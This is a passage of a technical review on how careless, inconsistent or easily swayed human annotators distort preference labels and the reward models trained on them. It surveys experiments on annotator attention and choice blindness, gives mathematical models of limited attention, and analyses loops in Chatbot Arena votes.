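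*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a smaller test on a different task. Annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form, and 19 for meaning. Repeating an exact rating on a scale with several points is harder than picking the same side again, so these annotators were probably more consistent. Similarity also depends less on taste than preference does.

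### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgements in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Both datasets contain ratings rather than choices between two responses. Someone can score a response 60 one day and 80 the next and still prefer it to the alternative both times, so inconsistent ratings don't necessarily mean that preference labels are unreliable.

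One study counted a person's ratings of two similar prompts as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

Neither percentage measures self-agreement cleanly. An appendix gives a much larger total for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, with 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 (55%). PRISM conversations begin with several models answering the same prompt, so most of these pairs probably compare scores for different answers, which should differ. The smaller set has the same problem, since only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts and responses, and only 44 of those also came from the same model.

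In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts were meant to differ in harmfulness. In about 100 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator gave the higher harm rating to the prompt meant to be more harmful, which the researchers' later analysis counts as correct.

The 44 exact repeats in PRISM are the best evidence. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four types:

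| Type | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no real preference | 25 | A correct answer about burying a geocache, scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference: the annotator forms a view on the spot | 14 | Cookbook advice in reply to a request for a story, scored 100 and 50 |
| Measurement artifact: the annotator misread or misunderstood something | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 91 and 50 |
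| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The greeting that received scores of 10, 50 and 100 is a non-attitude in this scheme. It may account for three of the 44 cases, since three scores make three pairs. The 44 cases also can't show how often people gave the same response a similar score twice, because the researchers selected cases where the scores differed.

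The researchers acknowledge that the sorting depends heavily on judgement. They report that content type strongly predicts the category, and they classed all 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. But they also used content type to help decide the category, so this finding is partly circular. Four of their published examples include a score of exactly 50, which might mean the annotator left the slider in the middle without making a judgement.

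PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words, and annotators' ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average ratings for those prompts also differed, at 80 and 65, so annotators in general seem to have found one wording more alarming. A pair about security research is better evidence of instability, because the averages were almost equal (48 and 49) but 22% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

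### The harm verdicts that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues' most quoted result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They measured consistency differently here, dividing the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. They then repeatedly drew five annotators from the whole group, the more consistent half, or the less consistent half, and compared the majority verdicts.

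The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent ratings are therefore biased towards leniency and won't cancel out as random noise would.

However, the measure has a serious flaw, because a theme can include both mild and severe prompts. An annotator who carefully distinguishes between them will have a high variance, while one who rates them all as very harmful will have a low variance and look consistent. This could explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter, and there is no independent standard by which to judge whether their verdicts were better.

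The 18.6% is also hard to trace. The appendix reports 17 changed verdicts using the more consistent half and 11 using the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be about 11%. The 18.6% may come from adding the two counts, since 28 changes would be nearly 19%. A majority verdict from five people can also change just because different people are in the sample, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened without filtering.

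### Could the annotators just have been careless?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain most of the inconsistency. They say the inconsistency persists among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear items, and that it varies with wording and content. The appendices contain no separate analysis of people who passed the checks, so readers can't judge the first claim.

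Random clicking, at least, probably explains little of the inconsistency in PluriHarms ratings. One pair of prompts asked for harmless public information about executives at Goldman Sachs, and only 5% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart. Two random ratings would differ by that much about half the time, so at most about 10% of annotators were clicking at random on that pair. If the same share did so on the other two pairs, random clicking would explain only about five of the 22 to 24 percentage points of inconsistency on those pairs.

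Carelessness can vary with the prompt, though. An annotator can see at a glance that a question about an executive's degree is harmless, but has to read closely to notice that two technical requests about a reactor amount to the same thing. Skimming would therefore cause more inconsistency on the technical prompts, just as unstable preferences would. Annotators may also pay less attention to dull material, which could explain some of the erratic scores for greetings.

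So inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but Ghafouri and colleagues haven't shown that it explains only a small part of the changes. Recording what people read each time would help settle this. If people read the full text both times and their scores still changed, skimming would not be a plausible reason.

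## Experiments that change what annotators are shown

Researchers can also change the task and see how the judgements change. If they randomly assign annotators to versions of the task, a consistent difference in the labels must come from the change, not from some comparisons being harder than others.

### Responses written for a different prompt

A simple way to test whether annotators check a response against the prompt is to show them a response to a different prompt. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this with Prolific crowdworkers in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. The prompts asked for a product description, a how-to guide or a summary of a news article. One group of annotators rated the overall quality of responses from 1 to 5, two at a time, and another group checked the same responses for ten kinds of error. Some pairs included a response that the same model had written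 for a different prompt.

Annotators rated the misplaced response lower than its partner more than 97% of the time. Someone rating at random would do so at most half the time, so no more than about 6% of the ratings can have been random. Nearly everyone must have read enough of the prompt to know what it was about. But a glance is enough to see that a guide to making sloe gin doesn't belong under a request for a news summary. The study didn't include subtler mismatches, such as an answer about paracetamol to a question about ibuprofen, which would be harder to notice.

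A more recent study, *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), got a much worse result from a check that also looks easy. It asked 124 Prolific workers to mark errors in one-line hotel advertisements, using the hotel's description as the source. Each worker saw ten examples, two of which were attention checks. One check was an advertisement promising views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the workers passed, although passing raised their pay from £8 to £12.60 an hour.

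The gap between the two figures is exaggerated because one counts ratings and the other counts people. If workers had to pass two independent checks, 24% passing both would mean that they passed about half of the individual checks. The task was also different, since workers had to mark the faulty words and not just give a lower score. Many marked too much, and when experts reviewed a sample, slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. In an earlier round of the same research, where people only had to say what type of error was present, about two thirds passed a single check. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that crowdworkers will always compare a text with its source, particularly when the source is long.

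Hosking and colleagues also looked at which errors annotators reported when a response was paired with the wrong prompt. Annotators correctly marked these responses down for relevance and for misrepresenting the request, and they didn't report more repetition, formatting errors or refusals. But they did report more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though moving a response to another prompt doesn't change its content. The instructions said that a correct but irrelevant response should pass on both counts.

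The researchers suspect that annotators form an early impression of a response that influences their other answers, which psychologists call a halo effect. Some annotators may instead have misread "factually incorrect" as "not the right answer to this question", but that wouldn't explain the extra self-contradictions. In either case, a dataset's separate scores for correctness and relevance may partly measure the same thing.

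### Confident answers and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious and unsure, to sound authoritative and persuasive, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers then checked the responses for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
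| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported far fewer errors than the researchers did in every row. The gap was widest for the authoritative responses, where crowdworkers reported less than a tenth as many errors, compared with more than half as many for the cautious responses.

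The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only 48 to 60 responses per row, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. The overall shortfall is much too large to be chance, but part of it comes from the scoring. Four crowdworkers checked each response, and the researchers used the majority answer, counting a tie as half an error. An error that only one crowdworker noticed was therefore not counted. If the crowdworkers noticed errors independently and raised no false alarms, the figures in the first row would mean that each caught about 30% of the errors, not 21%.

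It is also hard to change the tone of a response without changing what it says. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. A cleaner experiment would keep every claim the same and change only phrases such as "I think" or "certainly".

Annotators may have missed so many errors because they spent so little time on each pair. They earned 60p per pair, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read the prompt, which could be a whole news article, check two responses for at least seven kinds of error each, and score their quality. The instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but this left little time to do so, and annotators who don't look a claim up have to judge it by how plausible it sounds.

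Factual errors had less influence on overall quality scores than refusals did. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to avoid refusals more strongly than factual errors. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. The researchers say they can't tell which causes which, since a good answer may also sound more assertive.

### Switching the annotator's choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when a page misreports their choice. The method comes from a 2005 experiment in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and then had to explain their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. Psychologists call this failure to notice a switch "choice blindness".

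Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, and each judged 20 pairs of short responses from Anthropic's dataset, shown side by side. After half of the choices, a new page displayed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. In four of these ten cases, the displayed response was the one they had rejected. The page no longer showed the other response and did not identify the displayed one as A or B.

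People objected to only 18 of the 200 switches, leaving 91% undetected. Wu had language models sort the written reasons by which response they referred to, then checked the results by hand:

| What the reason referred to | Switched trials | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The switch itself | 18 | 9% |
| Something in the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Something in the response they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
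| Nothing specific to either | 71 | 35.5% |

The third row contains the most striking cases. In one, a person had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's name "the morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate.

But reasons like this were in the minority. Among the reasons that were specific enough to trace and came from people who hadn't objected, 69 matched the original choice and 42 matched the switched text. Wu interprets the 69 cases as a kind of implicit memory. I think a simpler explanation is that many people barely looked at the second page. They thought they knew what it said, remembered why they had made their choice, and typed the reason. If so, they had read the response they chose and could say what they liked about it, which is hardly a sign of carelessness.

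(Two answers to the same question often overlap, so some reasons may be in the wrong row. Wu could estimate how many by sorting the reasons from the unswitched trials in the same way.)

The 91% also includes people who noticed something but didn't say so. A trial counted as detected only if the person wrote in their reason that they hadn't chosen this response, so "this answer isn't very good" didn't count. Eleven people objected at least once, and nine more never objected but described the switch in a questionnaire afterwards. These nine may have assumed it was a software error, or worried that complaining would put their pay at risk. Some may have worked it out only when the questionnaire prompted them to think about it.

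The experiment does show that people were often only weakly committed to these choices. Someone with a strong reason to reject an answer, such as a dangerous claim about ibuprofen, would probably object when told they had picked it. An earlier study switched people's answers about moral issues, and participants noticed between a third and a half of the switches. Wu's participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close calls.

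This result doesn't show that the first choice was careless. Someone can read two responses properly, find one slightly better, and only vaguely remember the wording a few comparisons later. The result also doesn't mean that 91% of labels are unreliable, because in ordinary annotation the software saves the choice when the annotator clicks, and nobody switches it afterwards. A switch would also be easier to spot if the interface kept both responses on the screen.

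An experiment linking choice blindness to effort would need to record how much of each response people read before choosing. If people who read everything missed as many switches as people who skimmed, the misses would be evidence about memory rather than care. Including some pairs that differ greatly in quality would also help, because people should have firm preferences about them.

### Changing the question

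An annotator's answer can also depend on how the question is asked. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple video game. A vehicle crosses a grid, gaining points for coins and for reaching its goal, and losing points for each move. Participants first learned the scoring, then chose between pairs of short paths.

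People can sensibly choose between paths by counting the points each has earned so far or by judging how well the vehicle is being driven. These rules can conflict, since a path may pick up a coin while heading away from the goal. The researchers tried to steer people towards one rule or the other, then compared how well that rule predicted their choices and those of a control group.

| What changed | People in each group | Points rule | Good-driving rule |
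| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page displayed each path's score under the rule | 39–43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training in the rule | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training in the rule, then a different game | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Small shift | Slight shift, not significant |

The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage the points rule, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes". To encourage the good-driving rule, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making". Small group sizes can't fully explain the weak effect of wording, because training had a clear effect in groups of almost the same size. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly increased people's use of the good-driving rule instead, so changing the wording may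 have unintended effects.

Judging how well someone is driving takes more effort than adding up points, and people trained to do this reported more trouble concentrating by the second game. The researchers suspect that they were tired. A company that gives its annotators a long list of rules could have the same problem.

Choosing between paths on a grid is very different from judging chatbot answers, but Hosking and colleagues found something similar with text. Overall scores followed the listed errors more closely among people who had just gone through the list than among people who had never seen it. A checklist seems to change which faults people count, even when the final question is the same.

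Whether annotators compare responses or score them can matter even more. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks, either by picking the better of two or by scoring them against a detailed rubric. The researchers had prompted a language model to write answers at three levels of quality, so they knew which ones were supposed to be better. The lawyers' choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for rubric scores, and choosing took less than half as long as scoring.

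Direct comparison had hardly any such advantage for the students in the previous section, but they gave each response one overall score, whereas the lawyers had to follow somebody else's criteria. The lawyers' result may reflect these particular rubrics more than scoring in general.

Even experienced lawyers contradicted the intended order in a third of their choices. With about 51 choices per task, most of these errors cancelled out, and the combined rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match.

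### Changing the layout, and the time allowed

*DxHF* (2025) tests a page designed to help annotators compare responses. A language model splits each response into short claims. The page lists the claims in two columns, joins similar ones with lines, and fades those that matter less to the conversation. Each of 160 Prolific workers judged five comparisons with this layout and five with an ordinary one. They matched the original labels in Anthropic's dataset 66.3% of the time with the new layout and 61.6% with the ordinary one. The gain rose to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers left out people who had been completely certain.

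This is encouraging, but the study used only ten comparisons, and a few wrong labels among them could change the result. People also spent 18 seconds longer on each comparison with the new layout. They probably spent some of that time learning to use it, but some may have been extra thought, which could have improved their choices even without the lines and shading. A third group, with the old layout and a minimum time before they could answer, would separate the effect of extra thought from that of the lines and shading. There is also a risk that annotators will adopt the language model's view of what is important.

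A new layout can reduce agreement between annotators, at least for a while. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) gave six trained annotators a tool for highlighting words that a summary shared with its source. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement, fell from 0.59 to 0.46. However, they had used the old page for six months, and the new one also asked them to rank several summaries instead of picking the best of five. Agreement had risen to 0.52 by the last 100 items, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the drop. All six said that the highlighting was useful, but one of them never used it. The researchers suspect that annotators felt they had to praise the tool to keep their jobs, which is a good reason to be sceptical when annotators praise a new interface.

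None of these experiments gave people different time limits. Ghafouri and colleagues write that time pressure encourages snap judgements, which is plausible, but they don't test it. The results above suggest the effect would depend on the task, since the lawyers did better with the faster method and the crowdworkers did better with the slower layout.

### Not reading, not checking, or no settled preference

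Annotators seem to rarely skip the prompt entirely when they judge whole responses and know that their work has to pass checks. The wrong-prompt test is fairly good evidence of this, but it doesn't show whether they read responses to the end.

The missed factual errors look more like a failure to check than a failure to read. Annotators couldn't be swayed by a response's confident tone without reading it, so those who were swayed must have read at least part of it. The researchers didn't report where the errors were, so some may have been in passages that nobody reached.

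Carelessness probably doesn't explain the shifts that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found when the wording changed, because they removed people who failed tests of attention or understanding. The remaining participants may not have been inconsistent either, since "Which do you prefer?" leaves people to decide for themselves what counts. People with no settled view have to form one on the spot, and what they read on the page can influence it.

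Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish choices that vary because different legitimate considerations come to mind each time from choices that change with the wording of the question or the order of the responses. The first kind still reflects a weak preference, which a reward model can reasonably learn. From the second kind, the model would learn the effects of wording and order instead. More careful reading wouldn't solve this problem, but varying the wording and order would at least reveal it.

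One experiment could distinguish most of these failures. Researchers could put the same factual error near the start of a response for some annotators and near the end for others, record which words they read, and afterwards ask whether the claim was true. Annotators who never reached the error hadn't read enough, while those who read it and believed it hadn't checked it. Any who knew the claim was false but still chose the response had decided that something else mattered more.

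## A mathematical model of labels given with limited attention

To work out what a reward model learns from careless labels, researchers need a formula that relates how carefully annotators work to the labels they give. The simplest one assumes that annotators occasionally choose a label by coin flip.

### Coin flips

Liu and colleagues assume that an annotator judges some comparisons properly and labels the rest at random. Call the properly judged fraction the careful share, t. If a careful annotator would choose response A with probability p, the probability of a label for A is

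q = t × p + (1 − t) × 0.5 = 0.5 + t × (p − 0.5)

Suppose p is 0.8 and t is 0.7. Then q is 0.71, and the log-odds, which the Bradley-Terry model equates with the reward gap, shrink from 1.39 to 0.90. A reward model fitted to many such labels would learn about two thirds of the true gap. The gap shrinks more when the comparison is clearer. With t at 0.7, even a completely obvious choice gets the right label only 85% of the time, so the learned gap cannot exceed 1.73.

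Two annotators with the same t and p agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.5 + 2 × t² × (p − 0.5)²

Agreement depends only on t multiplied by (p − 0.5), so many combinations give the same result. Each of these produces the 63% agreement in Anthropic's 2022 data:

| Careful share | Chance that a careful annotator picks the better response |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 75.5% |
| 0.7 | 86.4% |
| 0.51 | 100% |

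An agreement rate therefore can't measure effort unless the developer already knows how clear the comparisons were.

Liu and colleagues also assume that t is the same for every comparison. They call this a simplification, and it makes the pay schemes they base on the model easier to design. The experiments on annotators suggest that the assumption is wrong. Crowdworkers rarely missed a response written for a different prompt but missed most factual errors, so how careful annotators appear depends on what they have to notice.

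### Attention as a multiplier

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set out the coin-flip model alongside an alternative in which the annotator's effort multiplies the reward gap. With a multiplier of 1, the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, and with a multiplier of 0, every label is random. This table compares a careful share of 0.7 with a multiplier of 0.7:

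| True reward gap | Better response chosen with full care | Coin-flip model | Multiplier model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 62% | 59% | 59% |
| 1.39 | 80% | 71% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 85% | 97% |

The multiplier and coin-flip models hardly differ when two answers are close in quality. When one answer is obviously worse, the multiplier model is more realistic for an annotator who reads a little of everything, because a little reading is enough to reject a terrible answer. The coin-flip model better describes an annotator who clicks through part of the work without looking.

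Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, lets the multiplier differ from one comparison to the next and adds another term:

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention multiplier × reward gap

The reward gap here is what an annotator would find after taking in all the relevant information and applying the developer's intended criteria. The default is a lean, unrelated to this gap, towards one response. It might come from the response's position, length or confident tone.

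The equation takes its form from rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims developed to describe people who find information costly to absorb. In this theory, a person decides how much to find out before choosing, so as to maximise

expected payoff − κ × information used

Here κ (kappa) is the cost of a unit of information. The information used is zero if the person would choose in the same way whatever the evidence turned out to be, and it grows as the choice depends more closely on the evidence. The best strategy for a given state of the evidence satisfies

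log-odds of choosing A = log(overall chance of choosing A / overall chance of choosing B) + payoff gap / κ

The first term is the default and 1/κ is the attention multiplier. Suppose an annotator thinks the two answers about ibuprofen are equally likely to be better, and that choosing correctly is worth 2 units. If κ is 1, the annotator chooses correctly 88% of the time. If κ is 4, because checking the drug interaction is tedious, this falls to 62%.

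The theory also explains why an annotator might sensibly not read the responses at all. When κ is 4, an annotator who starts out more than 62% sure that the friendlier answer will be better would not gain enough from reading to justify the effort, and should click on that answer without reading. The formula above doesn't cover this case, because it requires some chance of choosing either response.

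Xing presents the theory as motivation for the equation, not a proof of it. One questionable assumption is that the annotator's payoff reflects the developer's criteria. An annotator paid 60 cents per comparison may gain nothing by being right. If this annotator cares about the same differences as the developer but only a tenth as much, the multiplier is just smaller. But if the annotator mainly wants to avoid complaints from a supervisor, the payoff gap may be a different quantity.

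### Close calls and hidden differences

A comparison can produce a nearly even split because the responses are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that few annotators notice. Here is an invented example with no default:

| | Close call | Hidden difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward gap | 0.2 | 4 |
| Attention multiplier | 1 | 0.05 |
| Log-odds of choosing A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
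| Annotators who choose A | 55% | 55% |

Either way, a reward model learns a gap of 0.2. If B contains a dangerous claim about ibuprofen near the end, the reward model will score B almost as high as the safe answer.

A default can make the labels worse. Suppose B's friendly tone reduces the log-odds of choosing A by 1. In the hidden case, the log-odds fall to −0.8, and only 31% of annotators choose A. With full attention, 95% would still choose A despite B's tone.

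This also affects which comparisons a developer should label next. If the labels for a pair split evenly because nobody notices the difference, each new label is close to a coin flip and carries almost no information about the reward gap. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, labels are most informative about the gap when the split is close to even, so a developer relying on that model would have reason to buy more labels for these pairs.

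### How uneven attention can reverse a ranking

If the multiplier is the same everywhere and there are no defaults, limited attention does little harm. A multiplier of 0.5 halves every log-odds, so the reward model learns every gap between responses at half its size but still ranks the responses correctly. A developer can compensate by giving the reward more weight when training the chatbot.

Consistent defaults are more harmful. If annotators lean towards long responses by the same amount in every comparison, the reward model can fit their choices perfectly by adding a bonus for length. A large enough bonus would rank a worse response above a better one, and nobody could detect the problem from the fit.

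Uneven multipliers cause trouble even without defaults. Xing's example has three responses to one prompt, with true rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Let e be a small number:

| Comparison | True gap | Attention multiplier | Log-odds in the labels | Gap in the fitted scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 1 | e | e | −⅔e |
| A against C | 2 | ½e | e | 2⅔e |
| B against C | 1 | 5e | 5e | 3⅓e |

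Most annotators choose the better response in every comparison. But no set of scores can reproduce these log-odds, because gaps between scores have to add up. If A beats B by e and B beats C by 5e, A should beat C by 6e, but in the labels A beats C by only e.

The Bradley-Terry fit has to compromise. For small log-odds and equal numbers of labels on each pair, it is approximately a least-squares fit. Set C's score to 0 and call the other scores a and b. The fit minimises

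(a − b − e)² + (a − e)² + (b − 5e)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2e and 2b − a = 4e, so a = (8/3)e and b = (10/3)e. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, although A is the best response and beats B in a direct comparison. The gaps implied by the labels fail to add up by 5e, and the fit spreads this discrepancy evenly, changing each of the three gaps by (5/3)e, which is enough to reverse the small gap between A and B.

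Solving the Bradley-Terry equations exactly also produces the reversal. At e = 0.4, the exact solution gives A a score of about 0.98 and B about 1.11. When each pair has the same number of labels, the fit ranks responses by their average share of wins. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins only 40% against A but 88% against C, so its average is higher, at 64%.

This is a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how well they do on average against all the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) links preference learning to the Borda count when labels depend on something the model can't see, such as who the annotator was. A Borda count can pass over a candidate who beats every other one head to head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, and this happens to A.

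With these rewards, small log-odds and equal numbers of labels, the ranking reverses only if the attention multiplier for B against C is more than twice the sum of the other two, or more than four times each of them if they are equal. The reversal disappears if annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either with C, so the ranking depends partly on which pairs the developer chooses to ask about.

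Many datasets have only one pair of responses for each prompt, so this exact loop can't occur. But a reward model also learns from features that responses to different prompts share, and something similar can happen there. Imagine that annotators fully notice a difference in friendliness worth 1 point, but that a difference in accuracy worth 3 points gets a multiplier of only 0.1. From pairs that differ in just one of these ways, the reward model learns that the friendlier tone is worth 1 and the greater accuracy 0.3. Given a new pair in which A is more accurate and B is friendlier, it will prefer B by 0.7, when A is really better by 2. (These numbers are invented too.)

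### Why more of the same labels don't help

With enough labels, a developer can measure the log-odds for a pair as precisely as desired. But the reward gap, the multiplier and the default all feed into that one number, and many combinations produce it. The log-odds of 0.90 in the coin-flip example would also fit any of these:

| Reward gap | Attention multiplier | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 in favour of A | 1 | 0 |
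| 9 in favour of A | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 in favour of B | 1 | 1.9 towards A |

In statistical terms, the reward gap is not identified. Xing proves that for any rewards and multipliers, some set of defaults fits the data perfectly. A larger reward model can't solve this, because these combinations all predict the same labels.

If defaults are ruled out, the majority label for each pair shows which response is better, though not by how much. A developer with many labels per pair could then see that A beats B and notice that the fitted ranking is wrong, but a developer with only one label per pair has no majority to check.

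A developer can learn more about a near-even split by changing how much attention annotators give. Suppose 55% of annotators choose the accurate answer about ibuprofen, and this rises to 90% when they can look up drug interactions. In that case, the responses differed in a way that many annotators had missed. If the figure stays at 55%, either the responses are about equally good or the tool didn't help. Under the assumptions of the drift-diffusion model, response times can also help distinguish a missed difference from a small one.

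Asking people to choose the best of three responses can also reveal how their tastes for different responses are correlated, which pairwise choices can't. Suppose three responses are equally popular and two of them are nearly identical. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if all three were unrelated. When people pick the best of three, though, the distinctive response gets about half the votes and the near-copies share the rest. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that such choices are enough to recover both the average rewards and their correlations, if the rewards vary across people according to a bell curve. It doesn't show that three-way choices would separate reward from attention.

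### How many labels it takes

Even if a developer knew the multiplier and could rule out defaults, low attention would be expensive. Suppose the only question is which of two responses is better, and the gap is known to be δ in one direction or the other. Xing proves that any method with an error rate of at most α needs at least

n = 4 × (1 − 2α)² / (multiplier² × δ²)

labels. The square is what makes attention so valuable, since halving the multiplier makes the minimum four times as large. The next table uses a slightly tighter version of the formula, a gap of 1 and an error rate of 5%. The last column is an estimate of what a simple majority vote would need.

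| Attention multiplier | Chance that one label is right | Minimum number of labels | Labels needed for a majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 4 | about 11 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 14 | about 43 |
| 0.25 | 56% | 53 | about 170 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 325 | about 1,080 |

The coin-flip model leads to the same rule. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, study labels that flip at random with probability ε. An annotator with a careful share of t produces exactly this pattern, with ε = (1 − t)/2. For a simplified chatbot, they prove a limit on the training error that is proportional to

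1 / (1 − 2ε) × 1 / √n

where n is the number of labels. Since 1 − 2ε equals t, halving the careful share doubles this limit, and it takes four times as many labels to bring it back down. A careful share of 0.7 is equivalent to flipping 15% of labels and roughly doubles the number needed. Their result applies to a training method that corrects for the flips and knows how common they are.

If annotators spend twice as long on each comparison, the same budget buys half as many labels, but each label's information grows with the square of the multiplier. The labels therefore carry more information in total if the extra time raises the multiplier by more than about 41%. However, fewer comparisons also cover fewer topics, so the argument for spending longer on each one is strongest when annotators are rushing and the dataset already covers its topics well.

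### Looking for loops in Chatbot Arena

If attention is uneven, real comparisons should fail to add up in the same way as those in the three-response example. Xing looked for this in 57,477 votes from the website Chatbot Arena (now Arena) on 64 language models. Xing dropped ties and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

Xing fitted one score per model and measured the share of the variation in the log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce. This "cyclic share" was 4.2%. Chance alone would produce some cyclic variation, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes in which a single score per model was exactly right. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and was rarely as high as 4.2% (p = 0.008).

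The result is fairly robust. It holds when the minimum is 50 or 200 votes per pair, but weakens to p = 0.06 when ties count as half a win for each model. The effect is small. In the three-response example, the cyclic share is 31%. A small share suggests that a single score describes most of the voting well, though it doesn't rule out reversals between models with nearly equal scores.

Xing cautions that inattention isn't the only possible cause, because the votes pool many people and prompts. If three attentive people rank three models in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a loop like this is almost certain to occur somewhere when at least three people rank many responses, under a standard model of how their rankings vary.

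People who use Arena seem to differ systematically. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues analysed about 89,000 newer votes in 116 languages for *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026). Grok-4 ranked in the top five of 52 models overall but last on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Some of these differences may be noise, since they fitted scores to groups with as few as 50 votes, but grouping votes by language separated the models much more clearly than grouping them at random.

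Random guessing would produce loops even if annotators were equally careless on every pair. Suppose A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2, so A beats C by 4. If annotators label carefully 70% of the time and flip a coin otherwise, the log-odds become 1.19, 1.19 and 1.64. The first two add up to 2.38, well above the third.

Splitting the votes by type of prompt gives little support to the attention explanation. The excess was largest for coding (8.1%, against 4.5% expected by chance), where Xing thinks evaluation is hardest. But the coding result could be due to chance (p = 0.088), and there was no excess for mathematics, where checking an answer is often hard too.

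The strongest challenge comes from a much larger set of Arena votes. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million votes on 129 models and also found that one score per model doesn't fit. They grouped pairs by how closely the models were related, then estimated a multiplier for each group relative to unrelated models:

| Pair of models | Multiplier |
| --- | --- |
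| Versions of the same model | 1.37 |
| Different sizes from the same generation | 1.26 |
| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 |

For example, the scores imply that Llama 3 70B should beat the smaller Llama 3 8B 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between the two. The multipliers for related models were above 1, when they should be below 1 if similar answers were harder to tell apart. Related models did tie more often, and dropping ties could exaggerate the result, but the multipliers stayed above 1 when Bakshi and colleagues included ties.

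One explanation they give is that related models share most of their quirks. When two answers have the same tone and layout, these cancel out, and the choice depends on the few details that differ. This produces loops even if everybody reads carefully. (Xing noticed that some of the largest loops involved closely related versions of GPT-4, but attached no significance to it.)

A defender of the attention model could reply that differences are easier to spot between similar answers, so annotators attend more to what matters when comparing them. That may be right, but unless researchers measure attention separately, they can explain almost any pattern of votes by choosing suitable multipliers.

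Bakshi and colleagues' method might offer a way to test the model. They tied the multipliers to facts they had before looking at the votes, such as which lab made each model or how similar the answers' wording was. Giving every pair its own multiplier would have made the multipliers impossible to separate from the scores. An annotation team could do the same with the length of a response, the position of an error, or a record of what annotators read.

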